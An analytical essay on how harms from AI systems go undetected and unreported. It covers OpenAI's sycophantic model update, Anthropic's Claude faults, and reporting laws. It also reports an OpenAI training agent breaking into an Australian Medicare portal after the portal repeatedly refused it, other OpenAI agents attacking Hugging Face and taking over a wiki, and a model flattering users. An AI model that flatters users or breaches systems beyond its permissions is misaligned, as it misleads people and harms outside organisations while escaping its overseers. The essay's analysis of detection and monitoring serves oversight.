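OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. Its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

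Testing the model on more users would probably not have helped. OpenAI judged the trial partly by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people may well give a thumbs-up to an answer that flatters them. OpenAI had also used these ratings to train the update, which it believes made the model more agreeable, so the trial was a poor independent check on the training.

Anthropic's tests missed the 2025 faults partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a faulty version can still reach the right final answer. The length limit in Claude Code passed several weeks of testing. Anthropic found a 3% drop in performance on one test only after running a broader set during the investigation.

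A small drop in a model's accuracy is hard to distinguish from chance. Suppose a model solves 70% of test problems and a change reduces this to 67%. If engineers test each version on a different set of 500 problems, even two equally good versions would differ by at least 3 points in about 30% of comparisons. Detecting the drop four times out of five would take about 3,800 problems per version, or fewer if both versions attempted the same problems.

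User complaints were the main warning in both Anthropic incidents, but at first they looked like normal variation. The routing fault initially affected 0.8% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests among its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. Suppose a service normally gets 1,000 complaints a day, give or take 100, and a misrouted request is five times as likely as a normal one to cause a complaint. The fault would add 32 complaints a day at 0.8%, too few to stand out from the normal variation, and 640 at 16%.

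The fault also affected users unevenly because the system tended to send a user's follow-up requests to the same server. Some people had repeated problems while others had none, so their reports seemed to contradict each other. If Anthropic had routed every request independently, a user who sent 100 requests would have had a 55% chance of at least one going to the wrong server, given the initial rate of misrouting.

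In both incidents, three overlapping faults caused different symptoms for different groups of users at different times, so the complaints didn't point to one cause. When complaints jumped on 29 August, Anthropic did not immediately connect them with that day's routing change. For this reason, Google strongly advises testing only one new version at a time. A company that makes many changes a day may not be able to do this, but it can at least record which users received which change and compare their complaints.

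A change can also expose an existing fault. In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround for a problem with token selection. It removed the workaround in August 2025 because it believed it had fixed the cause, but this exposed a compiler fault that the workaround had been hiding. The fault appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated operations, so the same request could succeed once and fail the next time.

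Privacy rules slowed the investigation further. Anthropic limits when its engineers can read users' conversations, especially unreported ones, which protects users but makes examples of a fault harder to find. Users can help by reporting examples or studying their own records. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three* describes Stella Laurenzo's outside analysis of 6,852 Claude Code session files. She found that the agent had begun to edit code sooner and after less research. Not all her claims match Anthropic's account, but the symptoms she described broadly do.

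Anthropic's staff were unlikely to notice the deleted reasoning. Many used a different version of Claude Code from the public one, and even when staff tested the public version, an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning hid the bug in most sessions. The bug also required more than an hour of idle time, so a short test would never have triggered it. It passed several code reviews by people and software. When Anthropic later repeated the automated review with enough of the surrounding code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 did not.

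OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy and said it would block releases over behaviour problems, even if the only evidence is testers' judgement. Anthropic said it would run quality tests continuously on the live service, have more staff use the public version of Claude Code, and add waiting periods and gradual rollouts for changes that might reduce quality. Waiting periods will help only if someone measures the relevant behaviour during them, because a week of thumbs-up ratings could have made the sycophantic model look even better.

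### What a rollback cannot recall

Rolling back a model changes its future answers but doesn't undo what people have already done on its advice. OpenAI noted that many people use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. Suppose a user asks on Saturday whether to leave a job, gets enthusiastic encouragement and resigns. The user is still out of that job after OpenAI restores the old model on Monday. OpenAI can't easily identify or compensate such people, since it may not know who followed the advice or what they would have done otherwise.

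Any mistakes that Claude Code introduced into companies' programs in March also remained there after Anthropic reversed its changes in April. Anthropic reset all subscribers' usage limits, which partly compensated them for wasted use but did not repair their programs. One user quoted by InfoQ pointed out that a person working with the agent can notice a drop in quality and correct it, but in an automated process the drop may go unnoticed until several tasks later.

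A rollback removes good changes along with bad ones. The GPT-4o update included work on memory and more recent data, as well as the changes that made the model sycophantic. When OpenAI went back to the earlier version, it gave up any improvements in the update until it could release them separately.

All these models ran on servers that the companies or their partners controlled, so a company could replace a model for everyone. It can't do this after publishing a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, because anyone who has downloaded them can keep using, changing and sharing the model. The developer can remove the download page and offer a corrected version, but it can't make people switch, since a copied model can run without ever contacting its developer. CrowdStrike could at least send a corrected file to every computer that managed to connect.

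A developer that publishes a model's weights therefore cannot withdraw them if it later discovers a harmful ability. A staged release can still help if the developer first offers the model only through its own service for several months. During that time it can watch for faults and withdraw the model if necessary, before deciding whether to publish the weights. Releasing the weights to a small group is much less safe, because a single member can pass them on to everyone.

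## How long do harms stay hidden after the fact, and how soon must they be reported?

If an AI system harms people outside the company that runs it, the company has to discover what its system did and then tell them, and they often can't repair anything until they know. For them, the detection latency *L* includes both the delay in discovering the error and the delay in reporting it.

### The Medicare statistics portal

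IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reproduces much of OpenAI's account of what an experimental model did during training and testing in June 2026. The model, which OpenAI did not plan to release, lacked some of the safeguards in the company's public products. One of its tasks was to find government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. The model had trouble finding the figures in published statistics, so it broke into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a government website with totals on health spending. It ran commands on the server, retrieved internal files and wrote files of its own. OpenAI has found no evidence that it reached anyone's medical records.

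The dates below are in Australian time. Most come from government documents described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), and 22 September comes from Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

| Date | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
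| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public mailbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff read the email during a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and tells the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber agency | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office knows by about this date | 92 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 95 |

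OpenAI therefore took up to 54 days to detect the error and another 29 to notify the agency. Many accounts give a total of 84 days because they count from the US date of the access, 18 June, to the Australian date of the email, 10 September. A news agency report carried by KBIA, *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke*, dates the access to 18 July. This is probably a mistake, since Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave the date as 18 June, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Medicare Portal, Says Report*, and the government's documents support that date.

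OpenAI detected the break-in only because its agents had attacked another organisation, the AI platform Hugging Face, in July. That attack led OpenAI to search its records of earlier training and testing.

Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that Services Australia might never have detected an OpenAI agent's break-in to the Medicare portal. Albanese said the portal repeatedly refused the agent's requests before the agent found a way round, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Security monitoring looks for patterns such as a burst of refusals followed by commands running on the server. The government promised to examine why its security agencies had missed the break-in but published only the recommendations of its review,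 so it is not publicly known whether the portal, which was an old system, failed to record these events or nobody looked at the records.

### Why OpenAI waited

Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before speaking to the affected organisations. He said the company had since learned that it is better to inform them "even with partial information".

The first notice was inaccurate despite the delay. In the email, OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of access to credentials, such as passwords and keys, but its public statement on 28 September listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. A two-line warning in August could have given Services Australia the fact it most needed, that outsiders could run commands on its server without a password.

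Until the email arrived, OpenAI knew of this weakness but the server's owner did not. Anyone else who found it could also have used it. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, put the typical time between the discovery of a weakness and its exploitation at about ten hours, down from two and a half years. The 29-day wait was about 70 times that ten-hour figure.

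Albanese called the delay "way too long" and also objected to the use of a generic email address. Services Australia's public reporting page, *Report a cyber security system risk*, directs reports of cyber-attacks to the Australian Signals Directorate instead. OpenAI's email took five days to reach the Directorate. A better address might have saved most of that time, but OpenAI's own delays were much longer. Pearlman (2026), in *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, reports that Anthropic's head of safeguards told the same hearing that his company would have given notice "within a matter of days or sooner".

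According to the government, the harm was small. The data were totals, not personal records, and the government has since closed the portal and moved the data to a more secure system. But OpenAI had decided to wait because it did not yet know how serious the harm was.

### OpenAI's reporting framework

On 16 September, before the break-in became public, OpenAI introduced a procedure for disclosing misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety limits. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* presents the procedure together with six earlier cases. According to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*, OpenAI admitted that its previous disclosures had been "ad hoc" and that it had often held cases back until it could publish several together.

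Any employee can now flag a case. Safety staff then assign it to one of three tracks, which Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* describes:

- OpenAI aims to publish cases that need little further work within six business days.
- It aims to publish cases that need a minor investigation within 12 business days.
- Complex cases, including those where OpenAI may have to notify an outside organisation, have no fixed timetable.

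OpenAI said the Hugging Face attack would have gone on the slow track, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior* (2026). The Medicare case probably would have too. A 12-day target starting on 11 August, the US date of OpenAI's internal record, would have expired on 27 August, almost two weeks before the email.

A public report can reveal a weakness that the victim has not yet repaired, which is a good reason to publish complex cases slowly but not to delay a private warning. At the October hearing, Kwon said that OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately. This would fill the gap, but the promise has no specific deadline in hours and no outside body enforces it.

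The framework also depends on what OpenAI counts as an incident. In spring 2026, its agents took over a disused German wiki for software developers. OpenAI knew about the takeover but did not disclose it, and later said it was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. Outside researchers published the case in September.

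### When the legal clocks start

Three laws set deadlines for reporting serious AI incidents to public authorities.

| Law | Deadline | Start of the clock | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread incident or serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The provider or, in some cases, the business using the system becomes aware of the incident | 2 August 2026 in the original text |
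| California's SB 53 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers the incident or, for the shorter limit, the risk | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred | 1 January 2027 |

The EU deadlines are maximums. A provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system probably caused the incident, and it may send an incomplete report first. Article 73 covers only "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The EU has moved to postpone most of the rules for these systems to December 2027 or later, so the article may have little practical effect before then.

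None of the three laws would clearly have covered the Medicare case. The model was internal and was not a high-risk system on the European market. California's law applies to incidents that involve death, injury, catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely, and New York's law largely follows it. Reports under these laws also go to an authority, not to the victim, so somebody would still have had to warn Services Australia.

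If a 72-hour deadline had applied anyway, and the authority had passed the warning on at once, Services Australia would have learned of the break-in after 57 days instead of 83. Even an instant report would have come only after 54 days, because all these deadlines run from when someone becomes aware of the incident.

Such a deadline can even discourage a company from looking. Suppose a company suspects that one of its agents caused an incident last year. Searching its records would cost $1 million and would certainly find the incident, and reporting it would cost another $5 million in penalties and lost business. If the company doesn't search, there is a 20% chance that an outsider will discover the incident, which would also cost $5 million. Searching therefore costs $6 million, compared with an average of $1 million for not searching, and shortening the deadline from 15 days to one changes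 neither figure.

Lawmakers can change the incentive by protecting companies that report promptly, but in this example, even if reporting were free, searching and not searching would only cost the same. Lawmakers can also penalise companies for failing to search. If the company had to pay $40 million for an incident that outsiders found first, not searching would cost it $8 million on average, and it would search.

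Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep monitoring them after sale. In American aviation, a pilot who unintentionally breaks a rule can usually avoid a penalty by reporting it to a NASA-run system within ten days. The ten days start when the pilot became aware of the violation or should have, so a pilot who carelessly fails to notice a violation can still miss the deadline.

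Australia's government has accepted all 18 recommendations of its AI review, including one to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). HeadTopics reports that companies that report on time are expected to get some protection from penalties. The recommendations do not yet create a duty to report or set a starting date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

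### How long other industries take to notice

The best figures on how long harms stay hidden come from computer security. The security company Mandiant reports each year in *M-Trends* how long intruders stay in its clients' systems before someone detects them. The median was 416 days in 2011 and 11 days in 2024. In 2024, it was 10 days when the victim itself found the intruder, 26 days when an outsider, such as the police, gave the warning, and 5 days when the attackers announced themselves, usually to demand a ransom.

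Ransom only works if the victim knows about the attack, so part of the long-term fall reflects a change in attackers rather than defenders. The figures also leave out intrusions that nobody has found, so the true median is probably longer. Even so, Services Australia went 83 days before it received a warning, about three times the 2024 median for victims who learned from outsiders.

With medicines, recognising the cause of a harm takes longer than reporting it. American drug companies must report serious, unexpected side effects within 15 days of hearing about them. A single report rarely proves that the drug was the cause, because patients also fall ill for other reasons. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) found that, for medicines withdrawn between 1953 and 2013, the median time from the first report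 of a harmful reaction to the first withdrawal was six years. That includes the time regulators took to decide as well as to recognise the harm, and many of the cases predate modern reporting rules.

A drug's harm is harder to detect when it takes the form of a common illness. Thalidomide, a sedative from the 1950s, caused limb defects so unusual that individual doctors connected them with the drug. The painkiller Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks, which are common among the older people who often took it, so a doctor whose patient had one had little reason to suspect the drug. Its maker withdrew Vioxx in 2004, five years after launch, when a placebo-controlled trial showed the increased risk.

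### Harms that no one measures

Many possible harms from AI resemble those of Vioxx. A chatbot that slightly worsens many people's decisions leaves no evidence as obvious as the command records left by the agent in the Medicare case.

Suppose 2% of people with a long-term prescription stop taking their medicine each month, and a chatbot's answers raise this to 2.1% among its users. If 10 million users have such prescriptions, 10,000 more stop every month. Each has an ordinary reason, such as side effects or cost, and few would think to complain to the chatbot's developer. The developer's measures of speed, accuracy and satisfaction could all look normal.

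To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need to compare about 315,000 people who use the chatbot with the same number who don't. A large developer has enough users but doesn't know which of them stopped taking a medicine, while pharmacies have that information but don't know who asked a chatbot. If nearly everyone uses similar chatbots, there may be no suitable comparison group.

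A developer can keep a comparison group by releasing a new version to a random group of users first, then following users with and without it for months. This works only for outcomes someone has decided to measure, and following users' health or finances raises privacy problems. For harms of this kind, *L* may have no upper limit, and a reporting deadline has no effect on harms nobody has detected.

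### Searching stored logs

When agents leave records, companies can search them systematically for old errors. OpenAI's search covers about 50 petabytes of data. The company uses its own models to read the data on about 7,000 GPUs, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day, according to Information Age. By October, it had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents.

Thirty days of this work would cost at least $15 million, which a small developer could not afford. Checking a random sample is cheaper but works only for errors that recur. A 1% sample would have had a 1% chance of including the run in which an agent broke into the Medicare portal. Instead, a cheap first filter could select runs in which an outside website refused an agent's requests several times and then returned files, and the expensive model would read only those.

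A company can search for past incidents only as far back as it has kept its logs, just as it can roll a system back only as far as it has kept checkpoints. If OpenAI had deleted its logs after 30 days, the record of the Medicare break-in would have disappeared in mid-July, before the company found the incident in August. Pearlman reports that OpenAI's search goes back to November 2025. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, one of the six cases OpenAI published in September dates from October 2025, before the period the search covers.

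Privacy is a serious objection to keeping logs of customers' conversations for years. It is a weaker objection to keeping logs from training and testing, where the company sets the tasks itself, although an agent may still collect other people's data during those tasks. A company could therefore keep test logs much longer than customer logs.

Outsiders can search records too. The wiki that OpenAI's agents took over had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers used the wiki's edit history to rebuild deleted pages and found roughly 17,000 posts. Almost any alarm on the number of edits would have gone off at once, but apparently nobody was watching the site.

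Catching such failures as they happen would be better still. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the Medicare break-in and paged staff for an urgent review. There is no published test of that claim, but OpenAI could provide one by replaying the June run without live internet access and measuring how long the alarm takes.

### Shared alerts and planned corrections

An early warning from one company can help others detect harms sooner. A description of what to look for could prompt a rival to search its own records, as the Hugging Face attack prompted OpenAI to do. The main objection is that a company may disclose too early. Describing a weakness before it is repaired helps attackers, and an early account may be wrong, as OpenAI's first account of the credentials was. Australian officials also worried that OpenAI would announce the break-in before the government was ready.

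Security researchers usually tell the owner of a faulty system first and the public later, often after 90 days or once a repair is available. For AI incidents, the same approach would mean privately warning the victim within hours and sending other developers an alert that describes the agent's behaviour but not the victim's weakness. A full report could follow the repair. The early messages should state which facts are still uncertain, so that recipients don't dismiss a later correction or rely too much on the first version.

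A warning is more useful if the company has already decided how to respond. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) proposes that developers prepare a range of measures for models found to be dangerous after release. A developer could block certain users, limit how often people can use the model, disable an ability such as web browsing, prohibit some uses, or shut the model down. Partial measures matter because a company that can only choose between full service and shutdown may wait for more evidence than it should. The paper also recommends dedicated response teams and contracts that warn business customers about possible restrictions.

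Customers who depend on a model will object to losing access to it because of a suspicion, and a false alarm could interrupt legitimate work, such as a hospital's. The proposal also applies only where the developer controls access, so it would help little with models whose weights are public.

The Medicare agent ran on a model that OpenAI had not released, so plans for released models would need to extend to training and testing. OpenAI has since blocked live internet access in these research environments and given its models stored copies of web pages instead. It also paused tool-based training and testing of its most capable models, but only after the August discovery. A plan written beforehand could have specified when to cut off an agent's internet access, who had the authority to do it, and whom to call in Canberra.
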